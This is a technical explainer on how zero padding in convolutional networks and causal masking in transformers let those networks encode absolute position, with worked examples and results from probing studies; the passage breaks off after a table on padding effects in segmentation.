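# How zero padding and causal masking reveal absolute position to convolutional networks and transformers

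## Why were these networks thought not to know where they are?

A convolutional neural network is a long-established design for processing images, and a transformer is the design behind current language models. Both economise in the same way. They do not learn separate weights for the top-left corner of a picture or the fortieth word of a text; they learn one set of weights and apply it at every location. Since the weights are the same everywhere and the input carries no coordinates, such a network should have no means of telling one location from another. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, described this expectation for images: a filter can register what lies in front of it without registering where in the image that is. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still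 Learn Positional Information*, started from the matching premise for text, that the transformer's attention mechanism ignores the order of words. ("Know" is shorthand here. A network knows a location if someone could compute that location from the network's internal numbers.)

Both groups reported that this expectation is wrong, although the reasoning behind it is mostly correct and has only a small gap.

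### Convolution

A convolution slides a small array of weights, called the kernel or filter, along its input. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the input value underneath and adds the products to get the output. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, highlight that each output depends on only a few inputs and that the same weights are used at many locations. Researchers call this reuse "weight sharing". The outputs form a grid called a feature map, which is the input to the next layer.

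The kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts a cell's left neighbour from its right neighbour. It fits in six places on a signal of eight numbers, so it gives six outputs.

| | Signal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 5 2 0 0 0 0 | 5 2 −5 −2 0 0 |
| Moved one step right | 0 0 0 5 2 0 0 0 | 0 5 2 −5 −2 0 |

The output moves one step right along with the signal and is otherwise the same. This is translation equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give a short proof. Write $f$ for the signal and $\psi$ for the kernel, so that the output at $x$ is $\sum_y f(y)\,\psi(y-x)$. Shift the signal by $t$ and rename the summation variable:

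$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,\psi(y-x) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(y-(x-t)).$$

The right-hand side is the original output evaluated at $x-t$. The proof works because the kernel depends only on the difference $y-x$. Any function that acts on each value separately, such as the nonlinearity between layers, preserves the property, so a deep stack of convolutions has it too.

However, this result assumes that the signal has no ends, since the sum runs over all the integers. Cohen and Welling acknowledge this simplification and claim equivariance only "up to edge-effects". *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) likewise calls ordinary convolutional networks only approximately translation equivariant, because their inputs are finite. In the table, the pattern stays clear of both ends. If it were shifted far enough to the right, the 2 would drop off and the outputs would no longer match.

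Equivariance is easy to confuse with invariance, which Cohen and Welling treat as the special case where the output does not change at all. A network that draws an outline around a cat should be equivariant, since the outline has to follow the cat, while one that outputs the word "cat" should be invariant. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful inside a network, because invariant features cannot show whether an object's parts are arranged correctly.

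Equivariance should remove only absolute position, which is a location counted from a fixed edge, such as the image border or the first word. Relative position is the offset between two locations, and a convolution has it built in because its kernel distinguishes left from right. For example, if the 5 and the 2 in the original signal are swapped, the output begins 2, 5, −2, −5. As *Translution* (2025) puts it, a kernel learns a distinct parameter for each direction and distance within its window.

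### Attention

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token separately with the same weights, so only attention moves information between tokens, as *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) notes.

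In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the transformer, an attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score for how much $i$ should read from $j$. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

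$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. The subscripts only label the tokens, so the formula does not depend on how large $j$ is or whether it lies to the left or right of $i$.

A three-token example makes the consequence visible. Suppose the values of "dog", "bites" and "man" are the single numbers 4, 0 and 8, and the softmax produces these weights:

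| Token that attends | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "bites" | Weight on "man" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| bites | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| man | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |

The head outputs 4, 5, 3 for "dog bites man" and 3, 5, 4 for "man bites dog". Each word gets the same number in both sentences because the score between any two words is the same, so the information about who bit whom is lost. Adding more layers does not help, since the next layer receives the same three vectors in a different order.

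This property is called permutation equivariance. Reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this for any number of tokens. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of the input, the queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, so the table of scores $S$ becomes $PSP^\top$. Softmax works row by row, so the table of weights $A$ becomes $PAP^\top$. Multiplying by the values gives $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, which is the old output in the new order.

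Permutation equivariance is a much stronger symmetry than translation equivariance, because shuffling the elements of an input changes the offsets between them, while shifting them all together does not. Attention of this kind therefore has neither absolute nor relative position, whereas a convolution lacks only absolute position. A model without position information can perform much worse. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) reports BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, for English-to-German translation models. A model with no position information scored 12.5, and one with relative positions scored 25.8. A version that could distinguish only "to the left", "to the right" and "the same word" scored 25.5. These models were small by present standards, but in this task most of the benefit evidently came from direction,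 and exact distance added little.

### Positional encodings

Designers usually supply the missing order through a positional encoding, which is any explicit signal of token position in the embeddings or the attention scores. Learned encodings are trained vectors, one per position, added to the token embeddings at the input. Sinusoidal encodings instead use fixed sine and cosine values at many wavelengths. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and found nearly identical results. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers each attention score by an amount that grows linearly with the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that their score depends on the distance between them. A transformer with no positional encoding is called a NoPE transformer, or NoPos in some papers.

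Learned and sinusoidal encodings mark absolute position, while ALiBi and RoPE mark relative position. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) relates this difference to symmetry through the rule that attention is equivariant to any transformation that leaves its positional encoding unchanged. Attention with no encoding is therefore equivariant to all permutations, and attention with a relative encoding is equivariant to translations. In theory, then, attention with a relative encoding is like a convolution in that it can detect offsets but not absolute position.

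### Two operations with another purpose

That analysis leaves out two operations which engineers adopted for reasons unrelated to position.

The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn nothing useful if it could read the answer. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The resulting table of weights is lower triangular, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates, with nonzero entries in row $t$ only up to column $t$.

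The mask breaks the permutation proof because it stays fixed when the tokens are reordered. In the example above, "man" at the end of the sentence can still attend to all three words, and its output is still 3. At the start of the sentence it can attend only to itself, and its output is 8. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) stated the general result as a proposition, that masked self-attention is not permutation equivariant. Three years later, Haviv and colleagues could still present their finding as contrary to popular belief. The proposition establishes only that order affects the output, not that a model can recover a token's position. The obvious clue to position is that the mask gives each token a longer prefix than the token before it.

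The other operation, zero padding, is used to keep a convolution's output from shrinking. A kernel of width $k$ fits into a row of $i$ cells in only $i-k+1$ places, which is why eight numbers became six in the first table. Ten layers with a kernel of width three would shrink a row of 32 pixels to 12. Dumoulin and Visin show that adding $p$ zeros at each end gives an output of $i-k+2p+1$ cells, so when $k$ is odd, setting $p=(k-1)/2$ makes the output as long as the input. Islam and colleagues observe that researchers had long overlooked a side effect of this padding on what networks learn. Because the zeros lie only at the border, they mark where the border is.

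### What a probe can establish

To test whether a trained network encodes position, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the frozen network's activations. Islam and colleagues froze two widely used image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, and trained a small convolutional probe to predict a map of coordinates from their feature maps. Haviv and colleagues trained a separate two-layer probe on the output of each transformer layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied.

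A probe's success doesn't show that a network encodes position unless the experimenter rules out other explanations. The probe might work out the position itself. Islam and colleagues checked for this by training the same probe directly on the images, and in their main experiment they left padding out of the probe because it could have supplied position information. A probe might also memorise its training examples. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings via Similarity of Nearby Embeddings*, guarded against this by training their probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and testing it on sequences of the digits 0 to 4.

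None of these precautions shows that the network *uses* what the probe finds. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a space of hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, from which each attention head reads only a small part, and in which information persists until some layer deletes it. Averaging could leave a trace of position there that a probe decodes easily but no later layer reads. To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the output changes. Haviv and colleagues therefore tested the need for position in a separate experiment, in which they shuffled the tokens before a target. Shuffling disturbs relative order as well as absolute position, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of absolute position.

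### Circuits, and why researchers want one description

The distinction matters most to people who try to explain how networks work internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. Features are meaningful directions in a layer's activations. In one example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one, and the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Each weight in the grid corresponds to a relative position, so researchers can describe the circuit once and apply the description anywhere in the image.

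Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers. In a one-layer model they split each attention head into a query-key circuit, which determines where a token attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines how attending there changes the next-token prediction. They could write both as tables over pairs of vocabulary entries. A head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", for example, but the tables have no entry for where in the text the phrase occurs. They left position out deliberately, because there were several competing positional encodings and including them "would complicate our equations". They did find a few heads that were mainly positional, such as one that attends to the present or the previous token, but this is a preference for relative position, so the same description of the head applies throughout the text.

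Such a description is appealing partly because it is compact. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single output-value table already has some 2.5 billion entries, and a description that varied by position would need another table for each one. It also determines how widely a finding applies. Olah and colleagues hold that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, and a prediction tested on short prompts is much less useful if it fails two thousand tokens later. Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse engineering will eventually let researchers explain and anticipate safety problems in models, and these problems can arise anywhere in a text.

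All this assumes that circuits are position-independent, meaning that a circuit given the same local input performs the same computation wherever it is applied. Weight sharing guarantees the same weights at every location, but the activations they act on may still contain information about position. If a feature map near the border or the residual stream of a late token contains such information, the same weights can compute different things in different places. Do zero padding and the causal mask provide enough information about position, and do trained networks rely on it enough, that a single description of a circuit fails to hold at every position?

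## How does zero padding reveal location to a convolutional network?

Suppose seven pixels in a row all have the value 1, so nothing in the row distinguishes one from another. We add a zero at each end, slide the kernel (1, 1, 1) along the row, and repeat both steps on each output.

| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
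| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

If the row had no ends, every value would be 3 in layer 1, 9 in layer 2 and 27 in layer 3. The end pixels are lower in layer 1 because one of the three cells under the kernel is a padded zero. In layer 2, pixels 2 and 6 are also lower because they read the reduced values beside them. By layer 3 the first four pixels have four different values, so anyone who knows the table could tell from a pixel's value how far it is from the nearest end. Islam and colleagues describe the border as an anchor from which location information spreads across the image.

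A network can make a uniform row from any image by using a filter whose weights are all zero and whose bias (a constant added to every output) is 1, so that it outputs 1 everywhere. Hwang and Kang (2022), in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, build their proofs on this constant signal. Biases matter because zero padding can't be distinguished from a feature map's own values where those are already zero. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, fed an all-zero image to a trained traffic-light detector and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first average map was uniform because the padding matched the image. The biases had made its values nonzero, so the second map had a border one pixel wide whose values differed from the interior, and this border thickened in later layers.

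### How quickly the signal reaches the centre

In the table, the edge signal moves inward one pixel per layer. With a kernel of odd width $k$, it moves $(k-1)/2$ pixels per layer, because the kernel reads that many pixels on each side. Image classifiers commonly take pictures 224 pixels wide, so the middle pixels are 112 pixels from the padding. The signal would need 112 layers to reach them with kernels of width three, or 38 with kernels of width seven.

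Downsampling shortens the trip. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its kernel two cells at a time, which halves the width of the feature map. Neighbouring cells then stand for places two pixels apart in the image, so the next kernel of width three carries the signal two pixels instead of one. After five halvings it carries the signal 32 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the total reach. If layer $l$ has padding $p_l$ and stride $s_l$, then padding can affect the first cell of the final map as though the image had a margin of

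$$P=\sum_{l} p_l\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

pixels. The classifier VGG-16 has thirteen padded convolutions in five groups, with a halving after each group, and the sum is 2 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 90 pixels. At full resolution the same thirteen layers would reach only 13.

The final map of VGG-16 has 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel image. Each cell draws on a region 212 pixels wide. The first region starts 90 pixels outside the image and each subsequent one starts 32 pixels further along, so only the central cell's region lies wholly within the image. In ResNet-50, the regions are 483 pixels wide and the first starts 239 pixels outside the image, so padding on all four sides can influence every cell of the final map.

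Even where the signal arrives, it may be too weak to use. Each number in the table counts the paths by which the original 1s reach that cell. When the signal first arrives at pixel $i$, in layer $i$, it removes one path out of $3^i$, which is why the shortfalls there are 1 in 3, 1 in 9 and 1 in 27. At the middle of a 224-pixel row, the shortfall on arrival would be one part in about $10^{53}$, far too small to register in ordinary computer arithmetic. A kernel with equal weights therefore almost eliminates the signal over long distances, though other kernels preserve it.

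### From an edge to a coordinate

The table is also symmetric. Pixels 2 and 6 both have the value 22 in layer 3, so the value gives the distance to an edge but not which edge. An asymmetric kernel distinguishes the two edges. The right-minus-left kernel (−1, 0, 1) turns the uniform row into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the −1 at the right edge and keeps the 1 at the left.

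A kernel of (1, 0, 0) copies each cell's left neighbour, so each layer moves this mark one pixel to the right without weakening it. Hwang and Kang prove more generally that $n$ layers with kernels of width three can, to any desired accuracy, mark any one of the $n-1$ pixels nearest either end and leave the rest of the row at zero.

With a bias of 1 added to the copying kernel, each layer sets every pixel to its left neighbour's previous value plus 1. Starting from seven 1s, the first layer gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and the second gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. After six layers the row is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, so each pixel's value is its position in the row. This depends on the zero padding at the left end. If the padding repeated the end pixel instead, all seven values would increase by 1 at each layer and stay equal.

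Nonlinearities can also straighten out a signal that is unevenly spaced. The values 13, 22, 26 and 27 in layer 3 correspond to distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the gaps between them shrink towards the middle. Writing $r$ for ReLU, the function

$$1+\tfrac{1}{9}\,r(x-13)+\tfrac{5}{36}\,r(x-22)+\tfrac{3}{4}\,r(x-26)$$

converts each value into the matching distance. Its three ReLU terms are within the ability of a single small layer.

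A coordinate affects what the network computes once the network combines it with the image's content. Suppose a feature $x$ lies between 0 and 10, and a mark $m$ is 1 at one pixel and 0 elsewhere. Then $r(x+10m-10)$ equals $x$ at the marked pixel and zero everywhere else. This detects the feature at only one location, even though the weights are the same at every location. Hwang and Kang get the same effect by multiplying features by marks. They use it to prove that zero-padded convolutional networks can approximate any continuous function from a row of pixels to another of the same length, including functions that treat every pixel differently. For a row of $d$ pixels, with $d$ at least 4 and kernels of width three, this takes $d-1$ layers, the minimum needed for the last pixel to influence the first output.

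That proof shows what suitable weights could do, but not whether training finds them. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that training does find them, at least in part. In the deep networks it examined, at least 1.5 to 3 per cent of convolutional filters specialised in detecting the padded edge.

### Other ways to fill the border

Designers can fill the border with something other than zeros. Reflect padding mirrors the pixels near the image's edge, replicate padding repeats the edge pixel, and circular padding takes values from the opposite edge. *Partial Convolution based Padding* (2018) adapts partial convolution, a method for images with holes, to padding. It keeps the zeros but treats them as missing data, scaling up each output by the ratio of the kernel's full size to the number of real pixels under it. If only two of a kernel's three cells cover real pixels, it multiplies the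 output by 3/2.

| Padding | Seven 1s, kernel (1, 1, 1) | Seven 1s, kernel (−1, 0, 1) | Row 3 4 5 6 7 8 9, kernel (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 −1 | 4 2 2 2 2 2 −8 |
| Reflect | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 2 2 2 0 |
| Replicate | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 2 2 2 2 1 |
| Circular | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | −5 2 2 2 2 2 −5 |
| Partial | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 1.5 0 0 0 0 0 −1.5 | 6 2 2 2 2 2 −12 |

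With the kernel (1, 1, 1), only zero padding breaks the uniformity of the row. Reflect, replicate and circular padding keep the row uniform for every kernel, because the values they copy are the same as those already there. Partial convolution can make it uneven when the weights are unequal, because it corrects for how many weights have lost their pixel but not for which ones. That may be why Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, could read location about as well from a network with partial convolution as from one with ordinary zero padding. They give a similar explanation, that the zeros are still present and the rescaling artificially brightens the image beside them.

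When the image is not constant, as in the last column, every kind of padding leaves some trace at the border, but some traces depend more on the image than others. Padded zeros are the same for every image. Under reflect padding, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) always outputs 0 at the border, but it also outputs 0 in any flat region of the interior, so a single 0 could come from either place.

Circular padding joins the two ends of the row into a ring, and convolution on a ring is exactly equivariant to rotation. The jump of −5 comes from the picture itself, where a 9 now sits beside a 3, and it would move if the picture were rotated around the ring. A network could still learn that photographs tend to have a jump where the padding joins the sky at the top to the ground at the bottom. Islam, Kowal and colleagues suggest that this kind of discontinuity explains why circular padding often ranked next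 after the two zero-based methods in their comparison.

### Why removing the padding does not remove location

With no padding at all, the kernel (1, 1, 1) turns seven 1s into five 3s, and no cell carries a mark. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, argue that such a network can exploit location all the same, through the responses it fails to compute. They count how many of the kernel's weights meet each pixel as the kernel slides along. For seven pixels and a kernel of width three the counts are:

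| Type of convolution | Zeros at each end | Weights that meet pixels 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 | 1 2 3 3 3 2 1 |
| Same | 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| Full | 2 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 |

In valid convolution, pixel 1 is multiplied only by the left weight and pixel 7 only by the right weight. The kernel (0, 0, 1) therefore gives no response to a bright spot at pixel 1 but responds to an identical spot at pixel 7. Many classifiers end with global pooling, which keeps only the largest or the average value of each feature map and so should discard location. Here the largest value is 0 for the spot at pixel 1 and 1 for the spot at pixel 7, so the pooled value still depends on location. The problem is milder in same convolution. The kernel copies each cell's right neighbour, so the response to a spot at pixel 1 would land one cell outside the output. To demonstrate this, Kayhan and van Gemert trained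 a network with a single 5×5 kernel, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling to say whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. It classified the images perfectly, although the patches were identical.

Their remedy is full convolution, which pads the input with enough zeros that the filter applies every weight to every pixel. The output is larger than the input, and the extra cells hold responses that would otherwise be lost at the edge.

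They compared the options on black images that each contained a red and a green block. The network had to identify which colour was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom, so the network could get the answer from vertical position alone. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

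| Convolution | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The valid network relied completely on the shortcut, and the zero-padded network relied on it almost completely. The circular and full networks each scored the same on both sets, so they were not using vertical position. Circular padding did worse because wrapping creates new content. On a ring, a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right.

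In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far from the border a network can use location. They placed shrunken photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black square, surrounded the square with a black margin of up to 512 pixels, and trained networks to tell the two placements apart. BagNet-33, whose cells each see only 33 × 33 pixels, failed when the margin was large. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a margin of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from the centre of a 224-pixel image to its edge. Networks whose weights were frozen after ordinary training in image classification succeeded at greater distances than networks with frozen random weights, so ordinary training had evidently produced filters that carry location further inward.

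These results seem to conflict with a finding by Islam, Kowal and colleagues because the two groups examined different outputs. Islam, Kowal and colleagues found that when they padded the probe itself, a second ring of zeros made location easier to read, and they identify this setting with full convolution. Their probe reads individual cells, and full convolution makes the cells near the border more distinctive. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) turns seven 1s into 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. Kayhan and van Gemert looked at the pooled output, where it matters only that no response is lost. Full convolution keeps the responses at the edge, even though its individual cells still show where the edge is. With valid convolution, individual cells don't mark the edge, but the pooled output depends on where an object was.

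Full convolution helped most when training data were scarce. With 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 scored 31.1 per cent with full convolution and 26.4 with same convolution. With all the images, the two scored similarly. Full convolution also improved accuracy on shifted images, from 82.1 to 85.7 per cent for ResNet-34 but only from 87.0 to 87.8 for the much deeper ResNet-101. Some of these gains might come from the larger feature maps rather than the removal of location. Kayhan and van Gemert found that ResNet-50 took 15 per cent longer to train with full convolution, and Alsallakh and colleagues consider it impractical for the maps to grow after every layer.

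### Uneven padding in strided layers

Strided layers often treat the two ends of a row differently. With a zero added at each end of a row of seven 1s, the kernel (1, 1, 1) with a stride of 2 outputs 2, 3, 3, 2. With eight 1s, it outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, because the padded row has ten cells and the kernel's four positions cover only the first nine, leaving out the zero at the right end. Even a symmetric kernel can therefore produce different outputs at the left and right ends.

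Alsallakh and colleagues derive the condition for avoiding this. A kernel of width $k$ and stride $s$ that produces $h_{\text{out}}$ cells covers $s(h_{\text{out}}-1)+k$ cells of its input. The padded input has $h_{\text{in}}+2p$ cells, and the two lengths match when

$$h_{\text{in}}=s\,(h_{\text{out}}-1)+k-2p.$$

For a kernel of width three with one zero at each end and a stride of 2, this condition becomes $h_{\text{in}}=2h_{\text{out}}-1$, so the input width must be odd. A ResNet downsamples five times, and meeting the condition at all five layers requires an image width of the form $32a+1$, such as 225. The usual width of 224 fails at all five, so the kernel covers padding only at the top and left. VGG-16 avoids this problem because it downsamples with 2×2 pooling windows and no padding, which requires a multiple of 32, such as 224.

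The imbalance affects the learned weights. During training, a ResNet's filters are applied to zeros at the top and left of their windows more often than at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters in each layer and found that some averages next to downsampling layers were very lopsided. They retrained the networks on 225-pixel images, made by adding a constant row and column on randomly chosen sides, which gave the images no new information. The filters became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in five classifiers.

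They also suggest that uneven padding may partly explain the location information that earlier studies found in convolutional networks. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Islam and colleagues found location information in VGG-16 with 224-pixel images, where the padding is even, and the one-layer network of Kayhan and van Gemert distinguished top left from bottom right without downsampling.

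## How much location do trained convolutional networks carry, and do they use it?

In a 2020 probing experiment, Islam and colleagues took feature maps from five depths in VGG-16 and ResNet-152, both trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They resized the maps to 28 × 28, stacked them, and trained a single unpadded 3 × 3 convolution to predict a target image from the stack.

One target was a horizontal gradient, in which a pixel's brightness gives its distance from the side of the image. The others were a vertical gradient, a bright central spot that fades outwards, and two patterns of repeated stripes. Each target was the same for every photograph, so the probe could succeed on new photographs only if the feature maps contained something that varied with location regardless of what the photograph showed.

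The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe ranks all the pixels correctly by brightness and 0 when its output is unrelated to the target.

| Target | Probe on the raw image | Probe on VGG-16 | Probe on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gradient | .012 | .742 | .933 |
| Vertical gradient | .131 | .816 | .951 |
| Central spot | −.001 | .814 | .936 |
| Horizontal stripes | −.001 | .405 | .534 |
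| Vertical stripes | .006 | .374 | .520 |

The probe could not work out location by itself. Its small success with the vertical gradient on raw images probably comes from the photographs, which tend to be brighter at the top. On a scale from 0 at one side of the image to 1 at the other, guessing the middle every time gives an average error of .25, and the probe on raw images scored .251. The error was .149 with VGG-16 and .084 with ResNet-152, or about 33 and 19 pixels on a 224-pixel image. With either network, the probe could tell which part of the image a pixel was in, but it was far from finding the exact coordinate.

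Tests on blank images largely rule out picture content as the source of the position information. On all-black images the horizontal correlation was .751 for VGG-16 and .987 for ResNet-152, and on all-white images it was .873 and .994. These correlations are higher than those on photographs, so content seems to make position harder to predict. Islam and colleagues found the largest errors on faces, people, cats and aeroplanes.

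A probe with a 1×1 kernel, which reads one cell at a time, scored .542 on VGG-16, while a 7×7 kernel scored .828. Much of the location information therefore lies in how neighbouring cells differ. Location was much easier to read from deep layers than from shallow ones. The reach in this table comes from applying the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim to each group of layers in VGG-16.

| Layers | Reach of the padding | Horizontal gradient | Central spot |
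|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 pixels | .101 | .241 |
| Group 2 | 6 pixels | .344 | .404 |
| Group 3 | 18 pixels | .472 | .588 |
| Group 4 | 42 pixels | .610 | .653 |
| Group 5 | 90 pixels | .657 | .693 |
| All five | | .742 | .814 |

We would expect this pattern if location information spreads inward from the edge. Deeper groups also give the probe more feature maps, but the correlation still rises from group 4 to group 5, which both have 512.

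Islam and colleagues suggested that ResNet-152 scored higher because it uses different kernels or captures image content better. The gap could also arise because padding reaches farther in a ResNet and is uneven at 224 pixels. Repeating the probe with 225-pixel images would show whether the unevenness matters, but the study used only 224-pixel images.

### What happens without the padding

To find out where the information came from, Islam and colleagues removed all the padding from the trained VGG-16 and probed it again. The correlation fell from .742 to .381 for the horizontal gradient, from .814 to .359 for the central spot, and from .405 to .011 for horizontal stripes. They left out ResNet because its skip connections add feature maps of equal size, and the sizes no longer match without padding.

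The drop is hard to interpret, partly because VGG-16 was trained with zero padding. Removing the zeros gives every layer inputs unlike those it had in training, which could disrupt the features for reasons unrelated to location.

The map from the last group of convolutions also shrinks, from 14 cells across to 2 if the images stay 224 pixels wide. That group had given the best reading of location, but a 2 × 2 map stretched to 28 × 28 holds little detail about location. Some of the fall from .742 to .381 is probably due to this lost resolution.

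A correlation of .381 is also well above the probe's .012 on raw images, so padding can't be the only source of position information. Deep features might locate a pixel from the scene around it. Stretching maps of different sizes to a common size might also help, because the maps then line up differently in different parts of the image. Using a blank image would rule out help from the scene, but Islam and colleagues report this correlation only for photographs.

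Islam and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2021 follow-up that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding", which is a stronger claim than their results support. For each type of padding, they trained a small five-layer VGG from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and probed its last layer. Because each network was trained with the same padding it was probed with, this experiment avoids one objection to the earlier test.

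| Padding | Horizontal gradient | Central spot |
|---|---|---|
| Partial convolution | .424 | .604 |
| Zero | .406 | .591 |
| Circular | .296 | .455 |
| Replicate | .218 | .396 |
| Reflect | .212 | .409 |
| None | .204 | .429 |

Zero padding roughly doubles the horizontal correlation, but the unpadded network still carries some location information, about as much as the networks with reflect and replicate padding. It scores higher on the central spot, possibly because photographers usually put their subject near the middle. A probe that brightens foreground objects would therefore do fairly well without any signal from the edge.

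### Labelling pixels

Networks carry more location information when their task depends on it. Islam and colleagues trained one VGG to find the most eye-catching region of an image (saliency detection) and another to label every pixel with a class (semantic segmentation). The probe's correlation for the horizontal gradient was .969 in the saliency network and .982 in the segmentation network, compared with .742 in the classifier.

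Islam and colleagues also trained saliency and segmentation networks from scratch without padding. The F-measure on ECSSD, a saliency test set, fell from .78 to .36. For segmentation, the mean intersection over union (mIoU) fell from 23.1 to 12.3 per cent. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over classes. They took these losses as evidence that both tasks depend on location information from the padding.

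The follow-up by Islam and colleagues gives good reason for doubt. They placed each picture from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, in one cell of a 7 × 7 grid on a plain canvas. A VGG-11 network had to label each of the picture's pixels with the picture's class. They tested two versions of the network without padding, one that let the feature maps shrink and one that enlarged them by interpolation to keep their normal size.

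| VGG-11 | Final map | mIoU, black canvas | mIoU, white canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 7 × 7 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| No padding | 3 × 3 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| No padding, maps enlarged | 7 × 7 | 61.9 | 49.2 |

Enlarging the maps recovered 96 per cent of the loss on the black canvas and 81 per cent on the white one. Much of the fall from 23.1 to 12.3 could also be due to lost resolution. The correction is imperfect. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that interpolation misaligns the maps slightly, by amounts that vary across the image, and a network might learn location from this misalignment.

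They used the enlarged version in the rest of their grid experiments, most of which used ResNet-18. When the network only had to classify the picture, padding made little difference on a 3 × 3 grid. On a 13 × 13 white canvas, accuracy was 79.7 per cent with padding and 24.9 per cent without it. On a black canvas of the same size, accuracy was 81.7 per cent with padding and 78.8 per cent without it.

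Islam and colleagues' explanation for the collapse on white canvases, lost location, is doubtful because the right answer doesn't depend on where the picture is. A network that ignored location could score perfectly. The picture covers only one cell in 169, so an average over the whole feature map mostly reflects the canvas. A white canvas produces its own activity, which could outweigh the picture's, and Islam and colleagues mention noisy activations from non-black canvases.

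The paper's text also disagrees with its numbers about where padding helps. The text reports large gains for every class in segmentation, both in the corner of a 7 × 7 grid and at its centre. The scores by location are:

| Location and canvas | mIoU with padding | mIoU without padding |
|---|---|---|
| Corner, black | .66 | .65 |
| Corner, mean colour | .63 | .61 |
| Centre, black | .66 | .70 |
| Centre, mean colour | .66 | .67 |

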